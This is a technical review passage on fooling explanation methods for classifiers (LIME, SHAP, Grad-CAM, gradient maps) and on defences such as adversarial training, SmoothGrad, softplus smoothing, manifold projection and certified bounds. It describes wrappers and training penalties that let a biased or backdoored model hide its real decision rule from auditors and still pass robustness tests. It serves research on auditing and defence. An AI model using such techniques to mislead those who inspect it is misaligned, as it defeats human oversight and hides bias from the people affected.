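For the biased model alone, SHAP would give gender a score of $-1$ and the other two features 0. For the wrapped system, the scores are $-2/3$ for gender, $-2/3$ for income and $+1/3$ for taxes. Income now looks as important as gender, but the bias is still visible.

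More features make the bias easier to hide. With $d$ features, the others all keep one real person's values only when gender changes first or last in the order, and each of these positions has a weight of $1/d$. If the detector catches every other combination and $\psi$ ignores gender, gender's score is $-2/d$, or only $-0.1$ for 20 features.

Slack and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, US communities and German credit applicants. Their biased models decided by race or gender, yet LIME and SHAP could attribute the decisions to harmless features. Because the models' real rule was known, this is strong evidence that the attack works on tabular data, but it is weaker evidence for images, since none of the models were image classifiers. Babadi and Karimipour overstate the result when they describe the wrapper as giving arbitrary control over LIME and SHAP, because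 the control depends on how well the detector separates queries from real cases.

The attacker must supply the deployed system and anticipate how the explainer alters its inputs, but doesn't need gradients from the biased model. Anyone who can inspect the system could find the detector and the second model. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) builds the attack into the model itself and includes a version that works as a backdoor.

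## Do models trained against adversarial examples resist saliency fooling?

Adversarial training protects well against some attacks that alter the input, but not against attacks that alter the model. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) altered small photographs to make their Grad-CAM maps show a square. This worked on 99.8% of images with ordinary networks and on at most 0.3% with adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks were 12 to 17 percentage points less accurate. Two other recent studies reached less favourable conclusions, largely because they measured something different.

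Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made from its own training images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L_C(x+\delta,\, y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest cross-entropy an attacker can cause by changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. Most researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and clips each pixel's total change to $\epsilon$. The network then learns to classify the altered image correctly. This objective doesn't include saliency maps, so any protection for them is a side effect.

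### Steady predictions and steady maps

Prediction robustness is how well a model's predictions withstand small deliberate changes to the input. Explanation robustness is how well its saliency maps withstand deliberate manipulation. A small gradient keeps the score steady when the input changes slightly, while small second derivatives keep the gradient itself steady. A network can have one of these properties without the other.

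In the earlier example of $\max(a,b)$, the prediction is stable but the saliency map is not. If the other class always scores 0, the prediction at $(1, 0.99)$ stays the same under any change of less than 1 per input, but a change of just over 0.005 in each can switch the gradient from $a$ to $b$.

A linear classifier can have a stable gradient map but fragile predictions. Its gradient is the same for every image, so no input attack can change the map, as Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*. But with 3,072 inputs and weights of 0.1 or $-0.1$, changing every input by 8/255 in the right direction shifts the score by about 9.6.

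*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for models that select a few words of a text as the reason for a prediction. Inserting "yet coincidentally first as given" into a beer review left the predicted sentiment correct but changed the selected words. Earlier adversarial training for such models had tried only to protect the prediction.

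Adversarial training could still stabilise gradient maps indirectly. If the scores barely change anywhere near an image, the gradient there can't stay large over any distance. But normalised maps show only the gradient's direction. Dombrowski and colleagues' curvature theorem limits how fast this direction can turn, and training that halves both the gradient and the Hessian leaves that limit unchanged. So theory doesn't settle whether adversarial training helps.

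### Robust networks have clearer maps

Researchers first linked the two kinds of robustness because of how the maps look. Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks resemble the object in the picture much more than those of ordinary networks do. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explained this with a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $z^\top x$. The distance from an image $x$ to the nearest point where the prediction changes is

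$$\rho(x) = \frac{|z^\top x|}{\|z\|}$$

For the image $(3,4)$, the weights $(1,0)$ give a distance of 3, while the weights $(3,4)$ give 5, the largest possible for this image. The more robust classifier's gradient looks like the image because it points in the same direction. Etmann and colleagues apply the same distance formula to a network, with its gradient in place of $z$, and call the result the alignment. In deep networks, biases and nonlinearity weaken the link between alignment and robustness.

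"On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability" reports tests on 16 networks for MNIST and several versions of ResNet50 for ImageNet. Their robustness was varied by penalising the squared gradient of the loss, not by adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment between an image and its saliency map rose with median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off.

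These results explain why robust networks have clearer maps, but they aren't evidence that the maps resist fooling. An input attack can't change the gradient map of either linear classifier above, even though their alignments differ.

### Defences that protect the maps directly

Several defences add the maps to the training objective. Below, $\tilde x$ is an altered image, $\theta_0$ is the original network's weights and $d$ measures the distance between two maps.

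Robust attributional regularisation (RAR) was designed for Integrated Gradients. It adds a penalty to the adversarial loss:

$$L_C(\tilde x, y) + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{IG}(x, \tilde x)\|_1$$

Here Integrated Gradients explains the change in the loss between $x$ and $\tilde x$. By completeness, the penalty is at least as large as that change, so it also discourages changes in the loss. This links explanation robustness to prediction robustness. To apply RAR to Grad-CAM, Hahnemann and colleagues replaced the penalty with $\lambda\, d(h(x;\theta), h(\tilde x;\theta))$. They warn that a network could keep this penalty low by producing the same map for every image.

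FAR, a more general framework, avoids that problem by comparing the altered image's map with the original network's map of the unaltered image:

$$L_C(\tilde x, y) + \lambda\, d\big(h(\tilde x;\theta),\, h(x;\theta_0)\big)$$

Both defences have to differentiate through the map, which is slow. Tang and colleagues designed ATEX (Adversarial Training on EXplanations) to avoid this by constraining only the outputs:

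1. Compute the original network's map of an image, using SmoothGrad to reduce noise.
2. Move the image a random distance along the direction of the map, and record the original network's output there.
3. From that point, move a random distance at right angles to the map.
4. Train the new network to give the recorded output at the final point.

If the output stays constant when the input moves at right angles to the map, the gradient must keep pointing along the map. For $\max(a,b)$ at $(1, 0.9)$, the map is $(1,0)$. Raising $b$ by 0.15 would raise the original network's output to 1.05, but ATEX trains the new network to keep its output at 1, which reduces the influence of $b$.

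On FashionMNIST, Tang and colleagues tried to concentrate importance in a random 5-by-5-pixel patch. At the largest change they allowed, the rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack was 0.71 with ATEX and 0.54 for a network protected only by softplus functions. These correlations measure how well the original map survived but don't show how often the attack highlighted the patch.

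Joo and colleagues proposed a cosine criterion that penalises differences between the saliency maps of an image and a randomly altered copy. It combines the Euclidean distance between the maps with the cosine of the angle between them, which does not depend on their scale.

ATEX and the cosine criterion both train on random changes. An attacker searches for the worst change, and in an image with thousands of pixels, a random change will rarely come close to it.

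### A direct comparison on Grad-CAM

Hahnemann and colleagues compared these defences with three kinds of ordinary adversarial training. PGD-AT uses the objective at the start of this section. TRADES trains on the unaltered image and penalises the difference $D$ between its class probabilities and those of the altered image:

$$L_C(x,y) + \alpha\, D\big(P(x),\, P(\tilde x)\big)$$

MART trains on the altered image and adds a similar penalty, which counts for more when the network gives the correct class a low probability. X-TRADES adds two penalties on saliency maps to TRADES. One keeps the maps of unaltered images close to the original network's maps, and the other keeps the maps of altered images close to those of unaltered ones.

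The researchers used ResNet20, a small network, on CIFAR-10 and trained three networks for each defence. The attacker had full access to the network, could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels and took 500 steps. They retuned the attack for every defended network, because an attack tuned for another network can make a defence look stronger than it is. A map counted as fooled if its mean squared error from the square was below 0.084. They based this threshold on the judgements of seven people, an improvement on earlier thresholds set by eye.

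RAR, FAR and X-TRADES need attacks to train on. The table compares training on attacks that change only the map with training on attacks that change both the map and the prediction. The fooling rate is for an attack that tries to keep the prediction correct. The last column gives accuracy under an ordinary adversarial attack, which ignores the map. All values are percentages.

| Defence | Changes used in training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Fooling rate | Accuracy under attack |
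|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.9 | 99.8 | 4.9 |
| PGD-AT | Prediction attack | 76.1 | 0.3 | 45.5 |
| TRADES | Prediction attack | 79.8 | 0.3 | 41.2 |
| MART | Prediction attack | 74.6 | 0.1 | 49.1 |
| ATEX | Random | 87.8 | 30.8 | 10.6 |
| Cosine criterion | Random | 77.2 | 38.4 | 9.9 |
| RAR | Map attack | 87.1 | 98.3 | 8.5 |
| RAR | Attack on both | 82.1 | 0.4 | 34.3 |
| FAR | Map attack | 71.0 | 99.9 | 16.2 |
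| FAR | Attack on both | 77.8 | 1.3 | 32.6 |
| X-TRADES | Map attack | 88.1 | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| X-TRADES | Attack on both | 81.4 | 0.0 | 36.2 |

Ordinary adversarial training nearly eliminated the fooling and did far better than ATEX and the cosine criterion. It also kept the maps close to the originals. The Pearson correlation between the maps before and after the attack was about 0.9 for the three kinds of ordinary adversarial training, compared with 0.02 for the undefended networks. Because the correlation ignores scale, smaller map values alone can't explain this result.

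Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training is better than specialised defences. The table supports this for ATEX and the cosine criterion, but less clearly for the others. RAR and FAR failed when they trained on attacks that change only the map. When they trained on attacks that change both the map and the prediction, they worked nearly as well as ordinary adversarial training, and RAR kept slightly more accuracy. Their main disadvantage is that one pass through the training data took about 10 minutes, compared with about 1.5 for the ordinary methods.

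X-TRADES was the most efficient defence against fooling. A network trained with it on attacks that change only the map had a fooling rate of 0.2% and lost less than 4 points of accuracy. Hahnemann and colleagues put the loss at 5 to 22 points across all existing techniques. But the training did not make the network's predictions robust, and an ordinary adversarial attack still reduced its accuracy to 9.6%.

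Every defence that kept at least 30% accuracy under the ordinary attack had a fooling rate of 1.6% or less. In this experiment, prediction robustness was enough to protect Grad-CAM maps, but it wasn't necessary. Hahnemann and colleagues say the reason remains unclear.

The protection also worked against targets the defender had not anticipated. The researchers trained networks against maps that highlight one half of the image, then attacked those networks with the other half as the target. At most 1% of the maps counted as fooled.

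Adversarial training also changes the maps of unaltered images. For the three kinds of network given ordinary adversarial training, the maps correlated at 0.71 to 0.78 with the original networks' maps. Hahnemann and colleagues call these changes minimal, but a user comparing the two maps would probably see differences. No correct maps exist for these photographs, so the experiment can't show which network's maps are better.

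All the attacks used gradients. A defence can block a gradient search without making the map stable, as the ReLU does for gradient maps, so it would be useful to test an attack that only queries the network. The results come from one small network, one explanation method and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

### When the maps start further apart

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, argue that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly linked. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and varied $\alpha$, the weight of its penalty. They then altered each image to give it another image's saliency map, using 22,350 pairs drawn from 150 images.

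They measure explanation robustness by the squared distance between the new map and the target after the attack. The table shows the distance to the target before and after the attack, and the share of the starting distance that the attack removed, calculated from those two values.

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy under attack (%) | Starting distance ($\times 10^{-7}$) | Final distance ($\times 10^{-7}$) | Share removed (%) |
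|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 23.6 | 16.6 | 10.6 | 36 |
| 2 | 31.8 | 17.3 | 11.0 | 37 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 18.6 | 11.6 | 38 |

The maps became only slightly harder to move towards the target as the predictions became more robust. The attack removed 40% of the distance between the ordinary network's maps and the target, and 38% for the most robust network. The final distance nearly doubled, but the starting distance rose almost as much, so the final distance alone overstates the gain in explanation robustness.

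Chen and colleagues link larger starting distances to maps that highlight fewer pixels. If two maps each sum to one, spread their importance evenly over $k$ pixels and don't overlap, the squared distance between them is $2/k$, which is 0.02 for 100 pixels and 0.04 for 50. Concentrating the maps on half as many pixels can therefore double the squared distance without making either map more stable.

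They also tested a larger network, ResNet18, with a different form of adversarial training, essentially PGD-AT. The next table gives the share of the starting distance that the attack removed, calculated from their results for gradient times input.

| Data | Small network, ordinary (%) | Small network, adversarial (%) | ResNet18, ordinary (%) | ResNet18, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 22 | 20 | 45 | 15 |
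| FashionMNIST | 32 | 29 | 46 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 59 | 56 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 39 | 34 | 61 | 32 |
| TinyImageNet | 34 | 29 | 53 | 25 |

On ResNet18, adversarial training reduced the share on all five data sets, often by about half. On the small network, it made little difference on four data sets and increased the share on CIFAR-10. By this measure, adversarial training made the larger network's maps harder to fool, which agrees with the results for ResNet20. However, the measure doesn't show whether the final map looks like the target.

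Chen and colleagues then tried to change explanation robustness while leaving prediction robustness alone. Their method, SEP, adds a term to adversarial training that compares the maps of an image with and without random noise $\zeta$:

$$\lambda\,\|h(x+\zeta) - h(x)\|^2$$

A positive $\lambda$ rewards maps that stay the same under noise, and a negative one rewards maps that change. On the small network and CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack stayed between 34.9% and 35.3% in all three cases.

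| Training | Starting distance ($\times 10^{-7}$) | Final distance ($\times 10^{-7}$) | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59 |
| SEP, $\lambda = 50{,}000$ | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64 |
| SEP, $\lambda = -3{,}000$ | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60 |

Chen and colleagues take the sixfold difference in final distances as evidence that the two kinds of robustness are separate, but the attack reduced the distance by about the same proportion each time. Their pictures show that a positive $\lambda$ spreads the maps over more pixels, which makes any two maps similar before an attack begins. They describe the resulting small distance as lower explanation robustness in their experiments, but their conclusion says the same method improves explanation robustness. The X-TRADES network with stable maps and fragile predictions is stronger evidence that a network can have one kind of robustness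 without the other.

### Stable under noise, less stable relative to the scores

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found both a benefit and a drawback. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three data sets, using input gradients and Integrated Gradients. Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and they changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image. But it worsened a measure called relative output stability (ROS):

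$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{h(x)-h(x')}{h(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|S(x)-S(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Here $x'$ is a nearby image with the same predicted class, $S$ is the list of class scores, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A lower value means a more stable map. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same importance and close to 1 if a single pixel has all of it. The table gives the results for input gradients, with the ordinary network first in each pair.

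| Data | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 89.9; 79.9 | 0.54; 0.74 | 11.03; 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9; 80.5 | 0.49; 0.68 | 2.33; 2.55 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.3; 70.8 | 0.51; 0.53 | 2.74; 2.88 |

ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the scores, so it can rise even if the maps become more stable. Suppose a small change to the image alters an ordinary network's map by 40% and its scores by 4, which gives a ratio of 0.1. If adversarial training reduces those changes to 20% and 1, the ratio rises to 0.2, even though the map changes half as much.

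Sparse maps can raise the ratio further because the formula divides each pixel's change by its original importance. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 contributes 2, while one that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 contributes 0.2. The higher ROS values are therefore weak evidence that adversarially trained networks are easier to fool.

Bhusal and colleagues reduced ROS by adding a small block near the start of the network that blurs its feature maps and adds the result to the originals. With adversarial training, the block lowered ROS from 13.12 to 11.77 on FashionMNIST and from 2.88 to 2.77 on ImageNette, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 70.8% to 66.6%.

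In one study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision looked at gradient maps and rated their trust in the classification from 1 to 5. The average was 2.0 for ordinary networks, 3.1 for adversarially trained ones and 3.1 for networks with the blurring block. The students trusted the classification more when the maps were clearer, but the study did not test whether an attacker could make these networks produce a chosen map.

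### How far the three studies disagree

All three studies used CIFAR-10, so their designs can be set side by side. The last two rows give one result from each.

| | Hahnemann and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Bhusal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | Grad-CAM | Gradient times input | Input gradient |
| Change to the image | Search for a map that shows a square | Search for another image's map | Small change that keeps the class, with no target |
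| Measure | Share of maps close to the square | Distance left to the target | Change in the map divided by change in the scores |
| Better for the defender | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Ordinary network | 99.8% | 6.2 | 2.33 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.1 to 0.3% | 11.6 | 2.55 |

Differences in measurement explain much of the disagreement. Adversarial training looks helpful when judged by final distance, partly because the maps start further apart, and harmful when judged by ROS, partly because the scores move less. Only the fooling rate shows how often an attacker would reach a chosen map, and it gives the clearest result in favour of adversarial training.

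The choice of explanation method may account for some of the remaining differences in the results. Grad-CAM averages gradients, so changes in individual gradients can cancel out, whereas input gradients and gradient times input keep the gradient for every pixel. Strong results for Grad-CAM therefore may not carry over to pixel-level maps. The mixed results for the small network suggest that architecture matters too. Testing gradient maps on networks of several sizes, with a fixed target and a measured fooling rate, would help separate these possible causes.

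### An attacker who controls the training

Adversarial training offers no such protection against model attacks. Heo and colleagues first trained a ResNet50 adversarially on ImageNet, then began Location fooling of its Grad-CAM maps while continuing the adversarial training. In effect, they minimised

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L_C(x+\delta, y;\theta) + \lambda\, L_F(\theta)$$

The network kept roughly the same accuracy on ordinary images and on images altered by PGD, while the highlights in its example maps moved to the frame. This is good evidence that a network can make robust predictions and still produce false maps. Heo and colleagues show accuracy curves and pictures but report no fooling success rate for this network, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the attack works.

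Such an attack need not reduce prediction robustness. A term added equally to every class score can dominate the saliency map without changing the probabilities, even for adversarial examples, so accuracy under attack stays the same.

A defence that works through training protects a model only if the developer wants it to. A dishonest developer can leave the defence out, or keep it so that the model still passes a test of prediction robustness and add a fooling penalty. RAR and FAR have the same weakness, because the developer chooses which maps the penalties preserve.

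A buyer could run adversarial training again after receiving the model. The ResNet50 experiment doesn't show whether this would remove the false maps, because the fooling penalty stayed on throughout training. Like further training on the labels, it wouldn't directly push the network to undo a shift shared by all the logits, since PGD-AT, TRADES and MART all compute their losses from the probabilities.

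## Can a changed explanation method or a check on the model expose the fooling?

Changing the explanation method can undo much of the fooling without retraining the network. Averaging or smoothing the saliency maps works well against input attacks, and keeping only the part of the map along the data manifold works against one kind of model attack. Checks on the model have done worse. Adding noise to the weights did not reveal the 2019 attack, and the most successful repair so far targets backdoors that need a trigger.

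A published defence also has to work against an attacker who knows about it and puts the defended map into the loss in place of the ordinary one. Only some of the defences below have been tested against such an attacker.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Heo and colleagues applied Location fooling to the gradient maps of VGG19 and tracked its SmoothGrad maps during the training. The SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly fooled only after the network had lost about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy. Their other attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point on average.

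A short calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose the attacker changes a score by $g(x)$, and $g$ is never larger than $\epsilon$ on the image or its noisy copies. The plain gradient can still change by any amount, as the function $\epsilon\sin(\omega x)$ shows. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the change in the averaged slope along a direction $u$ of length 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u^\top \nabla g(x+\sigma z)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x+\sigma z)\,u^\top z\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

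The size of $u^\top z$ averages about 0.8, so the averaged slope changes by at most $0.8\,\epsilon/\sigma$, which is 0.008 for $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. To alter a SmoothGrad map, the attacker therefore has to change the scores of the noisy images substantially.

That does not always harm the model's predictions. Adding $K\,m^\top x$ to every class score changes the scores a great deal but leaves every prediction the same, and averaging does not alter the term's contribution to the gradient. Heo and colleagues appear to have penalised only the plain gradient map, so their loss did not reward changes that survive averaging. The 10 points therefore measure how poorly their attack transfers to SmoothGrad, not what an attacker who planned for the averaging would have to give up.

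A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Heo and colleagues took the result as evidence that SmoothGrad is more robust than the other methods. Later results are less encouraging. Bhalla and colleagues also attacked only the input gradient, with no loss in the model's accuracy, yet they describe the SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps in their example pictures as entirely uninterpretable.

The evidence for defenses against input attacks is better because it includes attacks aimed at the defense itself. Dombrowski and colleagues found that increasing SmoothGrad's noise gradually restores an altered image's original map. They then ran 100 attacks directly on SmoothGrad maps, each averaged over 10 noisy copies of the image. The resulting maps resembled their targets less than in attacks on ordinary maps, even though the images were changed at least as much.

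A few extreme values can distort an average, so *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) estimates the median instead. Its method, MeTFA, computes the maps of $N$ noisy copies and sorts the $N$ scores of each pixel. Whatever the distribution of the scores, each has an even chance of lying above the true median, so the number of scores above it follows a binomial distribution. With 10 copies, the true median lies between the second-lowest and the second-highest score with probability $1 - 22/1024$, or about 98%. MeTFA averages the scores inside such an interval and drops the rest.

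Gan and colleagues report that MeTFA helps against both ordinary and informed input attacks. But a median can be less safe than an average. In the $\max(a,b)$ example, the attacker moves the input from $(1, 0.99)$ to $(0.99, 1)$, which changes the map from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. If the user adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to both $a$ and $b$, about 64% of the copies have the attacker's map. The average is then $(0.36, 0.64)$, while the median is the attacker's map, $(0,1)$. Neither the median nor the average can remove a frame that a model attack has put into the map of every copy.

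### Smoothing the network with softplus functions

Dombrowski and colleagues also derived a defence from their curvature theorem, which limits the change in the map in proportion to $\beta$, the sharpness of the softplus. The user keeps the ReLU network for predictions but computes the map from a copy that uses softplus with $\beta$ around 1. This takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, usually 10 to 50.

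With $\beta = 1$, the map of $\max(a,b)$ at $(1, 0.99)$ is $(0.5025, 0.4975)$. After the attacker moves the input to $(0.99, 1)$, the map becomes $(0.4975, 0.5025)$. The importance of $a$ falls by only 0.005, whereas in the ReLU network it falls from 1 to 0.

This protection depends on how the user scales the map. Scaling to a sum of one, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, leaves the two maps almost identical. Min-max scaling turns them back into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, because it stretches any difference to the full range. This effect is most extreme in a map of two pixels, since in a larger map other pixels usually set the range.

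Smoothing also removes real information. At $(1, 0.5)$, only $a$ affects the output of the ReLU network, but the smoothed map is $(0.62, 0.38)$.

For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that softplus smoothing is the same as SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and a particular kind of noise. Let $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$. Its gradient is $w$ when $w^\top x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Averaged over noise $\varepsilon$, the gradient is therefore $w$ times the probability that $w^\top(x - \varepsilon)$ is positive. If the noise along $w$ follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve close to the normal one, this probability has the same formula as the slope of a softplus:

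$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla g(x-\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{w}{1+e^{-\beta\, w^\top x/\|w\|}} = \nabla\,\mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w^\top x)$$

The noise has a standard deviation of about $1.7/\beta$. In the $\max(a,b)$ example, the ReLU's weights are $(1,-1)$, which have length $\sqrt 2$, so a softplus with sharpness 1 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2. This is more than a hundred times the gap of 0.01 between the two inputs, so the smoothed map hardly depends on which input is larger. There is no such proof for deeper networks, but the two methods have been observed to produce similar-looking maps.

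In the experiments, lowering $\beta$ restored the original maps of altered images for all six explanation methods. Dombrowski and colleagues then attacked the smoothed maps directly, with $\beta = 0.8$, and the results matched their targets less well than in attacks on the ordinary maps. This comparison may favour the defence, because for most methods the search on the smoothed maps used only a third as many steps as the search on the ordinary maps. A smoother network may well need fewer steps, but they don't show results from longer searches, which would settle this.

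Smoothing does much less against model attacks. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, tried it on networks with the three kinds of backdoor that Noppel and colleagues introduced. For Grad-CAM and the related method Relevance-CAM, the median rank correlation with the original maps stayed below 0.3. This is unsurprising because Noppel and colleagues train their backdoors with softplus functions, so the attack already fits maps of a smoothed network. Tang and colleagues argue more generally that smoothing the explanation or the activation functions is not enough, and use this to motivate their own training method.

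### Projecting the map onto the data manifold

Anders and colleagues designed a defence that removes the freedom their own model attack exploits. At each image, they split the gradient into a part that runs along the data manifold and a part that leads off it, and keep only the first. If two networks $f$ and $\tilde f$ have the same scores everywhere on the manifold, they must have the same slopes along it. Writing $P$ for the projection onto the directions along the manifold, this means

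$$P\,\nabla \tilde f(x) = P\,\nabla f(x)$$

In the loan model, every applicant satisfies $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes} = 0$. The direction $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$ therefore leads off the manifold, and the projection subtracts the part of the gradient that points along it:

$$Pw = w - \frac{n^\top w}{n^\top n}\,n$$

For the original weights $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, $n^\top w$ is 0.04 and $n^\top n$ is 1.16, so the projected map is $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$. For the disguised weights $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, $n^\top w$ is 1,160.04, and subtracting the corresponding multiple of $n$ gives exactly the same map. Gender accounts for 88% of the total in both cases, so the disguise no longer works.

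For images, Anders and colleagues had to estimate $P$ from data. On FashionMNIST, they took 200 neighbours of each image from the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. If $q_1, \dots, q_{30}$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this surface, the projection is

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{30} q_i\,q_i^\top$$

The approach needs neighbours that are small variations of the image. MNIST and FashionMNIST have enough of them, but in CIFAR-10 the photographs with the most similar pixel values often show something quite different. For CIFAR-10, Anders and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder for each class. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. Small changes to the code move the reconstruction approximately along the manifold. The derivative of the reconstruction with respect to the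 code gives the directions of these movements, and a singular value decomposition selects the most important ones.

The estimate for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 GPUs. Anders and colleagues describe the same task for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging. Integrated Gradients poses an extra problem because most points on the path from the baseline lie off the manifold. The researchers use the original image's projection at every point on the path. They have no proof that this works, but it made the maps more robust in their tests.

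They also tested an attacker who knows of the defence, by training networks to show the number 42 in the projected maps. These maps stayed much further from the target than the ordinary maps had in the first attack. On FashionMNIST, this still held when they raised the weight of the map term, $\gamma$, from 4 to 9. Among the defences that change only the explanation method, this one has the best evidence of working against such an attacker.

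The attacker still has two ways around the projection. The manipulated network only has to match the original approximately, so the attacker can add a small, rapid ripple to the scores along the manifold, which changes the gradient there but barely changes the scores. The attacker can also add the same function to every class's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If this function varies along the manifold, the projection does not fully remove its gradient. The experiments do not test this second case, because the attack by Anders and colleagues penalised any change in the scores.

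### Explaining the difference between scores

DiffGradCAM, proposed by Piland and colleagues, removes the effect of a function that all the scores share. It computes the Grad-CAM weights from a difference instead of from the score of one class:

$$\Delta_c = S_c - B(\text{scores of the other classes})$$

$B$ can be the average of the other scores, their maximum, or the logarithm of the average of their exponentials, which is smooth and lies between the average and the maximum. A shared function cancels with all three choices.

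The choice of $B$ matters when there are many classes. On ordinary ImageNet networks, only the version that uses the average closely reproduces Grad-CAM. Maps based on the largest score differed from Grad-CAM by a mean squared error of 0.03 to 0.09. This is probably because the gradients of the 999 other scores largely cancel in the average, whereas the largest score includes the full gradient of one rival class. All versions take about as long to compute as Grad-CAM, at about 50 milliseconds per map.

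The next table adds more methods to the earlier comparison of four ImageNet networks before and after training with the border mask. It gives the mean squared change, so a lower value means a more resistant method. EigenCAM highlights the dominant pattern in the feature maps and ignores the class scores.

| Explanation method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
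| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, average | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, largest | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| DiffGradCAM, compromise | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| Grad-CAM++ on the difference, average | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| EigenCAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |

The average version's result on ConvNeXt contradicts Piland and colleagues' claim that the method is not susceptible to this attack. Explaining the difference barely improved Grad-CAM++, which was already hard to disturb on the other three networks.

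In example images from the seven-class iris networks, the Grad-CAM maps followed the border mask, while all three versions of DiffGradCAM still highlighted relevant parts of the eye. Neither experiment included an informed attacker, who would put $\Delta_c$ into the loss.

### Certified limits on the change in a map

Experiments with known attacks can't rule out a better one. A certificate can, because it is a proof that no attack within stated limits will succeed. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, developed one for gradient maps that covers small changes to the input, to the weights, or to both. It works as follows:

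1. Choose a range for each input value, $[x_i - \epsilon,\ x_i + \epsilon]$, and for each weight, $[W - \gamma|W|,\ W + \gamma|W|]$.
2. Carry these ranges forward through the layers and then back through the gradient calculation. This gives a lower and an upper limit for every entry of the map.
3. Within these limits, find the map closest to the attacker's target. For each pixel, this is the target value if the range contains it, and otherwise the nearer end of the range.
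4. If even this map is further from the target than the threshold for success, no attack within the chosen ranges can work.

For example, the one-neuron network $S(x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ux) + b$ has a slope of 2 when $u = 1$, $v = 2$ and $x = 1$. If both weights can change by at most 2.5%, the slope stays between 1.90 and 2.10, so its squared distance from a target of 0 can't fall below 3.6. The training step that earlier reduced this slope to 0.32 changed $u$ by 80% and $v$ by 20%, far outside the certified range.

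The limits are valid but can be loose. The entries of the gradient of $\max(a,b)$ always add up to 1. If $a$ and $b$ start at 1 and 0.99 and can each move by 0.01, the procedure gives both entries a range from 0 to 1, which allows impossible maps such as $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. In deep networks, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

For this reason, the certificate works best on networks trained for it using an extra loss term that narrows the ranges. Wicker and colleagues tested small pictures of skin lesions and chest X-rays, using 20 target masks with a bright 5 by 5 square in or near a corner. Only the specially trained networks received useful certificates, and they lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy on the skin lesions and 3 on the X-rays. The ordinary X-ray network also withstood most of the actual attacks, though the procedure couldn't prove that it would, so a network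 without a certificate isn't necessarily easy to fool.

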